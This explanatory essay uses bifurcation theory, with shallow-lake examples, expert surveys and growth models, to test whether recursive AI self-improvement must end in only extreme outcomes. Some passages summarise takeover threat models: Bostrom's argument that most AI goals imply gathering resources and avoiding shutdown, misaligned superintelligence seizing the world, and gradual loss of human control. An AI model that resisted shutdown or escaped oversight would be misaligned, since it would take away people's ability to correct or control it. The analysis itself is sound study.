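# Recursive self-improvement and all-or-nothing AI outcomes: a test by bifurcation theory

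## The question and the terms it needs

Many writers on artificial intelligence expect sufficiently capable AI to turn out either very well or very badly for humanity, with little in between. They usually base this on a feedback loop that the British statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines. Bifurcation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a small change in a system's conditions alters the number or stability of the states it can settle into. It can therefore test part of the claim by showing under which assumptions, if any, a loop like Good's has only two possible outcomes.

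### Good's loop

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes this passage along with the next sentence, which many quotations omit. In that sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument for the explosion does not establish whether the machine would be that docile.

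People now usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, in either a narrow or a wide sense. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic on how much of its own research it has handed to its models, uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), applies it to any case where AI systems help to make better AI systems, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. The wide sense better suits a question about feedback because it includes loops that involve people and doesn't assume that the gains will explode.

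### Speed, level and value

"Outcome" can mean how fast capability grows, how high it ends up, or how good the result is for people. An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), touches on all three. It imagines building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton, and finally teaching the machine its own construction and asking it for a larger and cheaper design. The "explosive" development that would follow refers to speed, meaning progress far faster than in any science before. Good treated the ceiling on machine intelligence as a separate question. He thought it "odds on" that there was none, but allowed that people might have to make do with machines that were merely very good at retrieving information. For people, the essay foresees giant strides in medicine, but also overpopulation and unemployment.

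Two peaks in one of these do not imply two peaks in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI reaches the limits of silicon chips in three years if the loop takes off and in thirty if it doesn't. Speed then has two peaks, but the final level has one, because the same chips limit progress in both cases. The final level can also have two peaks when speed has one. Two research programmes might climb at the same pace until one stalls for lack of suitable training data and the other finds a way round the shortage. There is no obvious reason why all intelligence explosions should end at the same level. Ord asks whether they must, and lists several such ceilings, from the physics of computing to flaws in whichever AI system started the process.

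The link to value is looser still. Two worlds could match in speed and level but differ in whether their AI systems do what people intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Anthropic leaves this open even for fully automated research, where models might find solutions that people have missed, or today's rare misbehaviour might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. A large difference in speed might also make only a modest difference to most lives, at least for a while. The company points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. So proving that AI progress must either fizzle or explode would not show that the future must be either wonderful or terrible. That would take a further argument about what people and institutions do with the capability and what the systems do themselves.

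### A lake that is clear or murky

Ecologists have worked on a similar problem for decades, and shallow lakes are their standard example. Some are clear and full of underwater plants, while others are thick with algae. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) explains how each condition sustains itself. In a clear lake, plants hold down the sediment, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. In a murky lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, so waves and foraging fish stir up the bare mud, and fish eat the animals that feed on algae.

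The *state* of the lake is its condition at a given moment, simplified here to a single number, x, for its murkiness. The rate at which x changes is dx/dt. When dx/dt is zero, the lake stays as it is, and if it also returns to that state after a small disturbance, the state is a *stable state*. *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer and Carpenter, 2003) illustrates this with a ball in a landscape. The ball's position is the state of the lake, and a valley floor is a stable state. A ridge separates two valleys. The ball could balance on top, but the slightest push would send it down one side or the other, so the ridge is an *unstable threshold*. A valley's *basin is* all the ground from which the ball would roll into it. Temporarily removing most of the fish can push a murky lake over the ridge, after which it continues to clear without help.

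A small model in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) helps explain what decides whether the landscape has one valley or two. It builds dx/dt from an inflow of nutrients, a removal of nutrients that grows with x, and a recycling of nutrients from within the lake that also grows with x. Recycling is the feedback, and its *feedback gain* is how much a small increase in murkiness raises the rate of further increase. For AI, capability takes the place of murkiness.

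*Damping* is whatever weakens an increase as it passes round the loop. Removal is a kind of damping called a *restoring force*. The murkier the water, the more nutrient leaves it, so an excess shrinks and the lake returns to its earlier state. Other damping only slows the increase. If the lake bed released its nutrients more and more slowly and nothing removed them, the water would cloud at a falling rate but never clear. In the landscape, a restoring force is a slope, while damping that only slows is mud on level ground. Economists build this second kind into most growth models of AI by assuming that new ideas get harder to find. Ord notes that diminishing returns of the standard form cannot by themselves stop the climb, let alone reverse it.

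Suppose recycling in the model adds at most 1 unit of murkiness a year. It adds half that amount when murkiness is 1, and rises steeply around that point. Suppose also that removal each year equals the current murkiness. With an inflow of 0.5, the lake has resting points at about 0.50, 1 and 1.45, and the one at 1 is the ridge. At a murkiness of 0.95, inflow and recycling together add about 0.90 while removal takes away 0.95, so the water clears until murkiness reaches about 0.50. At 1.05, inflow and recycling add more than removal takes away, so the water clouds until murkiness reaches about 1.45.

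These figures depend on how steeply recycling rises, which is controlled by an exponent in the model, set here to 8. With an exponent of 2, the lake has a single resting point at every inflow, even though the feedback is still there. Two stable states are possible only if recycling, at its steepest, rises faster with murkiness than removal does. Recycling must also level off, because otherwise removal would never catch up with it and the lake would have no murkier stable state to settle in.

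If the inflow rises slowly, as it might when farms spread around the lake, the clear valley gets shallower, and its floor and the ridge move towards each other. At an inflow of about 0.66 they meet and vanish, which is a *fold bifurcation*. The murkiness, which had risen only gradually from 0.50 to 0.77, then jumps to about 1.64. Cutting the inflow back to 0.65 does not bring the clear water back, because the lake is still in the murky valley, which disappears only when the inflow falls below about 0.39. A system shows *hysteresis* when undoing the change that caused a jump does not undo the jump. Some changes cannot be reversed at any inflow, such as the extinction of a species that lived only in that lake. Mathematicians call a state that a system cannot leave an *absorbing state*.

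Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is a field example of this pattern. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, report that the lake lost its plant-rich state in the late 1960s, with phosphorus above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and regained it only when phosphorus was below 0.10. This looks much like a fold, but Scheffer and Carpenter warn that any system that responds slowly will trace a similar loop when conditions rise and then fall, even if it doesn't have two stable states.

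The textbook example is itself in dispute. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) gathered data on 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They reasoned that if lakes have two stable states, averaging over several years should smooth out the noise and leave two distinct clusters, but they found only one. With five-year averages, phosphorus and nitrogen together accounted for about 84% of the variation in chlorophyll, a measure of algae, which leaves little for two separate states to explain. Only 99 of the lakes had records long enough for the five-year calculation, so it doesn't rule out two stable states in a particular lake such as Veluwe, but it counts against treating them as the normal condition of shallow lakes. The mathematics of the fold is sound either way, but it is unclear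 how many real lakes fit it.

### Bimodal and bistable

*Bimodal* describes a distribution with two separate peaks. The distribution might show how many lakes have each level of murkiness, or one forecaster's probabilities for the murkiness of a single lake. *Bistable* describes a mechanism that lets a system settle into either of two stable states under identical conditions, depending on where it starts or what disturbs it. The two terms often appear together, but each can apply without the other.

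A survey of a hundred lakes can be bimodal even if none of the lakes is bistable. Suppose half the lakes lie among farms and half in forest, and each has exactly one stable state for the nutrients it receives. The survey will still show a murky peak and a clear peak, because the lakes near farms receive more nutrients. Two peaks can also appear if lakes respond so steeply to nutrients that hardly any fall in the middle, again with a single stable state at each nutrient level. Scheffer and Carpenter give both possibilities as reasons why several peaks do not establish several stable states. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether there is a farm upstream of a lake should give a two-peaked forecast for it, and the peaks then reflect the forecaster's ignorance of the farm.

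A survey can also show a single peak when a system has two stable states. If a hundred identical lakes all start clear and nothing disturbs them much, they will all stay clear, although the murky state is also stable. Even when both states occur, the usual statistical tests often miss the second peak in data sets as small as most in ecology. Scheffer and Carpenter conclude that a lack of such hints does not rule out alternative states.

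Inferring a bistable mechanism from a bimodal pattern requires evidence about the feedback itself. In *Positive feedbacks and alternative stable states in forest leaf types*, ecologists found two peaks, evergreen and deciduous, across the temperate forests of the Northern Hemisphere that differences in environment alone could not explain. They then measured the feedback. Trees among neighbours of their own leaf type grew 4–43% faster, and young trees established themselves at 4–7 times the rate. In simulations, feedbacks like these were necessary and sufficient to produce the two forest states, with hysteresis between them. Together, this evidence makes a much better case for bistability than the two peaks alone. AI development has happened only once, so a two-peaked distribution of its outcomes can only show how likely someone thinks each outcome is.

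### Kinds of evidence

For AI, the most plentiful evidence is expert judgement, expressed in arguments and surveys, which shows what informed people expect and why. If their answers form two peaks, the peaks describe their beliefs, which may or may not reflect a bistable mechanism.

Mathematical models can show which assumptions about gain and damping are enough to produce two stable states, and which produce only faster or slower growth. Identifying a positive feedback loop is not enough to settle this, because, as Scheffer and colleagues stress, such a loop is compatible with anything from a smooth response to strong hysteresis, depending largely on its strength. Every model leaves things out. Scheffer and Carpenter borrow the biologist Richard Levins's phrase "the truth is the intersection of independent lies", and are reassured when models built in different ways agree.

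The numbers have to come from measurements of how much AI now speeds up AI research and how quickly that research gets harder. These measurements bear most directly on speed. A measured speed-up gives no information about a ceiling that nobody has reached yet, and it is even further from showing whether the result is good for people.

Controlled experiments are the most direct test of bistability. An experimenter can start copies of a system from different points under the same conditions and see whether they settle into different states. They can also disturb a system briefly and check whether the effect lasts, or raise a condition and lower it again to look for hysteresis. Showing that a system has only one stable state means showing that it settles there from every starting point, which Scheffer and Carpenter consider very difficult in practice. Nobody can run these experiments on the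 AI industry as a whole, but researchers could run them on small AI systems that train or modify themselves.

Finally, other fields have experience with warning signals. The best known is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state nears its end. Such signals would be valuable for AI if they worked there. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, theory gives more reason to expect critical slowing down in shallow lakes than in any other ecosystem the review covers. But *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* classified nine long-term lake records and found that many accepted shifts were not transitions of the kind the theory describes, and that most of the signals performed poorly.

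## Who expects only extreme outcomes, who does not, and what surveys show

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two arguments for extreme outcomes, only one of which depends on self-improving machines. The older argument, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), sorts humanity's long-run prospects into four families: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau not far above today's condition, and a "posthuman" condition. Any of several changes would count as posthuman, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. Bostrom argues that humanity is less likely to remain in either of the two middle families the further ahead one looks. A civilisation that keeps collapsing and recovering needs some mechanism that always stops the collapse before extinction and the recovery before a breakthrough. Over many thousands of years, that mechanism would probably fail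 at least once. Because extinction is permanent, the probability that it has happened can only rise over time.

This argument is about the level capability eventually reaches, and it relies on long stretches of time. It gives no reason to expect intermediate outcomes to disappear this century, and a plateau could last if technology has a ceiling not far above today's level. It also doesn't settle whether the outcome would be good, since a civilisation of a trillion people could be miserable.

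*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. People supply nearly all the effort at first, but later the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence also adds to optimization power. This feedback loop makes the gains accelerate unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast as optimization power.

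The speed of a takeoff matters largely because it affects whether rivals can catch up. If the leading project is six months ahead, a thirty-year takeoff gives competitors time to copy or steal its methods, but a one-week takeoff ends before theirs begin. The leader may then hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world, and the future would depend on the goals of a single winner. Bostrom holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A winner with carelessly chosen goals would probably be a disaster for people.

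Self-improvement therefore supports only the first part of the argument, about speed. The step to a wonderful or terrible future depends on lock-in and on goals that are indifferent to people, and either could arise without a fast takeoff. The outcome could also fall between those extremes, since a government with a decisive advantage might use it to run the world in a dull and mildly corrupt way for a very long time.

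Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has also made two different cases. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats recursive self-improvement as an investment, where the return is the extra intelligence an AI system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Much of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection kept favouring larger brains for millions of years, which would be surprising if each addition had brought much less than the last. Yudkowsky leans towards expecting an intelligence explosion but treats the size of the return as an open research question. The inference from evolution is loose, because natural selection improved brains from the outside and no brain has yet redesigned itself.

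The second case is about value. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers cannot choose what an AI system ends up wanting, because they train it rather than design it part by part. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any of the resulting preferences would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live. Self-improvement is one route to such a system, but the argument would be the same if a company got there by training larger models. If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, they predict only one outcome, extinction, and the alternative is that nobody builds it.

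The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known short version of the all-or-nothing view in 2016, at the opening of a research centre in Cambridge. He said powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. He mentioned the end of disease and poverty as possible benefits, and autonomous weapons, new ways for a few people to oppress the many, and machines whose will conflicts with ours as dangers. His claim was about how good or bad the result would be, and he offered no mechanism that would rule out the outcomes in between.

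In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr. Its chart extends the history of American income per person along four possible paths to the middle of the century. Income shoots upwards in a benign singularity and drops to zero in an extinction. The other two paths, which lie between these extremes, are the long-term trend and a slightly steeper version with a boost from AI. Both extremes assume that machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, and income is only a rough measure of value. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either extreme much weight and took the two middle paths most seriously.

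### The case for something in between

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and rejected the idea of a single winner. He argues that capability comes mostly from many small improvements, scattered across organisations that trade with and copy one another. To pull away, one project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. This is compatible with very fast growth, and Hanson has argued elsewhere that the world economy might one day double every few weeks or months. But if he is right about where capability comes from, a fast takeoff need not lead to one group or machine deciding everyone's future.

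Yudkowsky replied that humans and chimpanzees have broadly similar brains, yet only humans went to the Moon, so a few design changes can matter more than any number of small additions. Since then, large general models have replaced many specialised systems, which fits Yudkowsky's view better, but several competing companies build them, which fits Hanson's.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds a system that is superb at research, someone will build one that is merely good at it, and that system will already be changing the economy. At 3% growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be unlike anything in history.

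In published conversations in 2021, Yudkowsky answered that the economy is a poor gauge, because regulation and slow adoption might keep output close to its old trend until systems became powerful enough to bypass them. The jump would then look sudden. Christiano's argument doesn't imply a mild outcome either. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he described people gradually losing control to systems that pursue easily measured goals. In that scenario, the speed of change could be intermediate while the outcome for people was still extreme.

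The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find, and that a process with many steps tends to move at the pace of its slowest step, so speeding up the others eventually gains little. Physics also limits chips and energy, and large increases in computing resources have often produced much smaller increases in performance. Thorstad concludes that sustained, accelerating self-improvement is a strong claim and that its defenders haven't supplied strong enough evidence for it.

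All of these are forms of damping, and a defender of the intelligence explosion can accept them all. Progress still accelerates if AI systems multiply research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, and growth models express this condition as a threshold. Thorstad's paper is a good reason not to assume an explosion, but whether one can happen depends on numbers that are missing from the general argument.

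Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, supports a more recent version of the bottleneck argument with a small mathematical model of a researcher choosing which hypothesis to test next. Intelligence is the probability β that the researcher picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and a fraction r of the hypotheses are worth testing. The chance of a productive test is then β + (1 − β)r.

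When one hypothesis in ten is worth testing, a researcher with β = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of choosing a good one and a researcher with β = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance, so the cleverer researcher is about 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Being cleverer also doesn't shorten the tests themselves. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose correctly needed 902 units of time in a physical setting with slow tests, compared with 9.4 in a digital one.

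The ceiling comes from the assumption that intelligence helps only in choosing among hypotheses. A better researcher might also design a cheaper test, run many tests at once, or learn more from each. The bottleneck also matters most for physical inventions. Luuk treats purely digital work as the main exception, and much AI research is digital. So the model gives more reason to doubt that a superintelligence could invent new physical technology in a few days than to doubt that software could improve quickly.

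The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and people and organisations changing how they work. The last step took decades for electricity, and they expect it to take decades for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their use of "normal" allows for effects as large as electricity's, but they expect those effects to arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond. They also argue that people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system is allowed to do. Their case therefore addresses both how fast AI affects society and how good or bad the result is.

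One reply is that AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it, so the self-improvement loop might move faster than adoption in the rest of society. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly accepted a related point. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and several of the writers behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027* agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence, if developed and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology. The two sides still disagree, mostly about whether and when that will happen.

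### How much a good future could vary

Most of these writers treat "good" as one region. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse question this in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), where they ask how much of the best achievable value a future would contain if it avoided every obvious catastrophe. A rich and peaceful civilisation could still lose most of that value through one moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds that it wrongly thinks cannot suffer. If several such factors matter and their effects multiply, moderate failures on each can also lose most of the value. With invented numbers, a civilisation that scores 80% on each of ten factors ends up with about 11% of the possible value.

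Whether outcomes count as extreme depends on the moral theory. On views that MacAskill and Moorhouse call easygoing, a future with plenty of happiness and freedom is already close to the best one, so most survivable futures bunch near the top. On fussy views, which they think more plausible, only a narrow set of futures comes close, so most survivable futures bunch near the bottom and the great ones form a thin tail. The distribution of value across the same possible futures can therefore peak in different places, or have a different number of peaks, depending on the moral theory.

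Astronomical stakes have a similar effect. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom pointed out how many lives the resources of the galaxies might support. On a scale long enough to show that future, a comfortable century on Earth and a terrible one are almost the same point. This can justify caring a great deal about extinction, but it is not evidence about how likely the outcomes in between are.

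### What AI researchers answered

The largest survey on the subject, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, asked about value directly. The group contacted everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 of them replied in October 2023. Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still treated this survey as the most recent large survey of experts. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for the 2,704 people who answered this question.

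| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than now | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as the end of humanity | 9% | 5% |

The averages have a single peak, at "on balance good". Respondents gave the two extremes a combined 32% and the three middle answers 68%. The five labels are not equal steps on a scale, so "extremely good" might cover a much wider range of futures than "more or less neutral". Even so, a group that expected only extremes would not have put two-thirds of its probability on the middle answers.

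Earlier surveys found much the same distribution. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median probability given to "extremely good" outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three surveys. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

The wording of the questions affects the answers. The survey also gave each respondent one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, and the means were 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4%, with the highest figures for the version that named human inability to control AI as the cause. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger effect on dates.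 Its aggregate forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. The response rate was 15%. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that this had skewed the answers and found nothing large. Still, the numbers are best read as rough because they are so sensitive to phrasing.

A separate group of 299 respondents considered a version of Good's argument, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. According to AI Impacts, 9% thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 20% likely, 24% about even, 24% unlikely and 23% quite unlikely. Other respondents estimated the probability that a speed-up of that general size would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median estimates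 were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, so the typical respondent expected progress to accelerate dramatically eventually, but not immediately.

Interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 covered the same loop in more depth. The researchers came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers largely agreed that AI systems would progress from assistants to autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

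### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts, forecasters with strong records ("superforecasters") and members of the public new questions every month. In spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which measures how much a technology changes society, for better or worse. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave an average probability of 35% to level 8, a technology of the century like electricity, 24% to level 9, a technology of the millennium, and 11% to level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. The remaining 30% or so went to lower levels. The distribution has one peak and has moved up a little since summer 2025. On a separate question, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over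 the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive.

The panel's answers on speed also cluster in the middle. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030 and reported averages of 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. A reader objected in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* that this summary misreported the answers. The question asked how panellists would describe the world in 2030, so the figures are better read as forecasts of that vote than as probabilities of the scenarios.

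The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is one of the few surveys to link the speed of AI progress to how good or bad the outcome is. It asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2% if AI remains no more than a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Rapid progress therefore made the estimate five times as high, but still left a 90% chance of no such catastrophe this century. The question leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control, so 10% understates the total probability of terrible outcomes.

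These experts have tended to underestimate how fast AI will progress. In late 2025, their median forecast was that AI would reach 33% accuracy on a test of difficult programming problems by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. That record is a reason to give less weight to their dates for AI progress. It is less of a reason to discount their views about value, because someone who underestimates how soon a capability arrives may still be right about what people will do with it.

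Survey answers depend at least as much on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the original survey. People who attend an event on existential risk are more worried than most, and the two questions were not quite identical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another worried sample, in which three-quarters of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of more than 10%, while 38% of respondents in the AI Impacts survey gave them at least 10%.

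### Divided minds or divided camps

Expert opinion could have two peaks for two reasons, and the AI Impacts survey answers fit neither well. Each expert might expect the future to be either wonderful or terrible without knowing which, or half the experts might be confident of a wonderful future and the other half of a terrible one.

Most respondents spread their probability widely. Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. These respondents did not necessarily expect only extreme outcomes. Only about one respondent in ten gave 25% or more to extremely bad outcomes, so no more than about a tenth of the sample can have held a view with a large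 peak at each end. Smaller second peaks are possible, and could be counted from the anonymised answers, which are public.

Some people hold one-sided views. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 11% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave zero probability to a neutral or bad outcome. But the 2023 answers don't seem to split into two opposing groups. On the intelligence explosion, "about even" was as popular as any other answer, whereas a split would have left few people near the middle. Estimates of extinction risk cluster at low numbers, with a long tail of high ones that pulls the means up to two to three times the medians.

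Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total variation in the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert's own answers, and 51% from disagreement between experts. These figures don't show whether the experts' forecasts are spread smoothly or separated by a gap. Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar answers, so profession explained little of the disagreement. This suggests that the difference the interviewers found between companies and universities may not hold more widely.

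Public debate looks much more like two camps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of these, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral. When optimistic conclusions were paired with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other outright, compared with 37% for conclusions about AI's effect on jobs. The labels describe a speaker's attitude, not a probability, so someone who puts the risk at 10% could be labeled an optimist or a pessimist. Podcast guests also tend to be people with definite views.

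According to Koçak and colleagues, the two sides differ mostly in their predictions and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. But LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with a gradual advance, while Yampolskiy believes that a single failure could be final. They disagree partly about how fast AI will advance and partly about whether people can recover from a mistake. The question of recovery is close to asking whether the system has a restoring force.

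Some of the disagreement may also be about timing. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. Neither group moved far towards the other, and they remained about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their medians were closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, on a broader question about severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being.

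## Growth models: when self-improvement fades, accelerates or blows up

Most recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that economists wrote with human researchers in mind. It describes how far research effort can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### The standard model

The equation is called the idea production function. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

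dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace of progress. Below 1 it less than doubles it, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a workforce of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1 it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage.

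The feedback enters through E. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently the software uses those chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with c = k^λ and ε = λ − β.

The percentage growth rate, g, is dA/dt divided by A, which equals cA^ε. If the growth exponent ε is positive, progress accelerates as software improves; if it is negative, progress slows. Since ε = β(r − 1), where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, ε is positive when r is above 1 and negative when r is below 1.

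The step E = kA is easiest to defend when software improves by needing less computing power to run. If it improves by getting smarter, the step also requires a judgement about how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion to A, but call that assumption "potentially questionable".

The letter r means different things in different papers. Ord writes the model as dA/dt = kA^r, so his r is 1 + ε, while other papers use r for λ/β. Both versions have their threshold at 1. Chan and colleagues' central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, give almost the same number for both (1.39 for Ord's r and 1.386 for λ/β), but only because β is close to 1. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, Ord's r would be 1.2 and λ/β would be 1.4. From here on, r means λ/β.

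### A worked example

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take ε = 0.39 and an initial growth rate of 0.154 a month, purely as an illustration. At a constant 0.154 a month, software quality would double every 4.5 months. To see what happens when the rate isn't constant, it helps to follow g itself. Because g = cA^ε, the percentage growth of g is ε times the percentage growth of A, which is g. Therefore

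dg/dt = εg².

Equivalently, 1/g falls by ε every month. It starts at 1/0.154, or about 6.5 months, and falls by 0.39 each month, so it reaches zero after 1/(εg), or about 16.7 months. At that point, both the growth rate and A become infinite. Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date in a model is called singular growth, and the date is best read as the latest point at which the model could still apply.

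In the model, progress after 15 months is ten times as fast as at the start, and software quality has risen roughly 370-fold. Both then grow to infinity over the last 1.7 months.

Chan and colleagues give a similar-looking figure of 17 months, but for a different quantity, the time to complete nine doublings. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. They assume that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. An infinite series of doublings would then take 19 months in total. They regard the infinity as impossible in practice, since some problems have to be solved in order and chips can only run so fast.

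The blow-up date is also less robust than the threshold. Ord says λ is at most 1 in the standard theory, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and the value of 1.40 is above that limit. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.386, ε drops to about 0.28 and the blow-up moves from 16.7 months to about 23.

With ε = −0.39, the same arithmetic gives growth that fades. Each month 1/g rises by 0.39, so the growth rate halves in the first 16.7 months and halves again by month 50. After ten years, software quality is still about 220 times its starting value, compared with about a hundred million times if the initial rate had held.

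### A threshold without two stable states

In the lake model, water just below a murkiness of 1 cleared and water just above it clouded. The equation dg/dt = εg² has no such dividing line, because dg/dt has the same sign as ε whatever the growth rate or the starting level. Two projects with the same exponents therefore cannot end up with one fading and the other exploding. A project that began with half the software quality would follow the same curve about five months behind.

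The growth rate has a single equilibrium, at zero. It moves towards zero when ε is negative and away from zero when ε is positive. This makes ε = 0 a threshold, and a small change in conditions can carry a system across it. But the model can't produce a fold, because a fold needs a stable and an unstable equilibrium that can meet, and the model has only one equilibrium.

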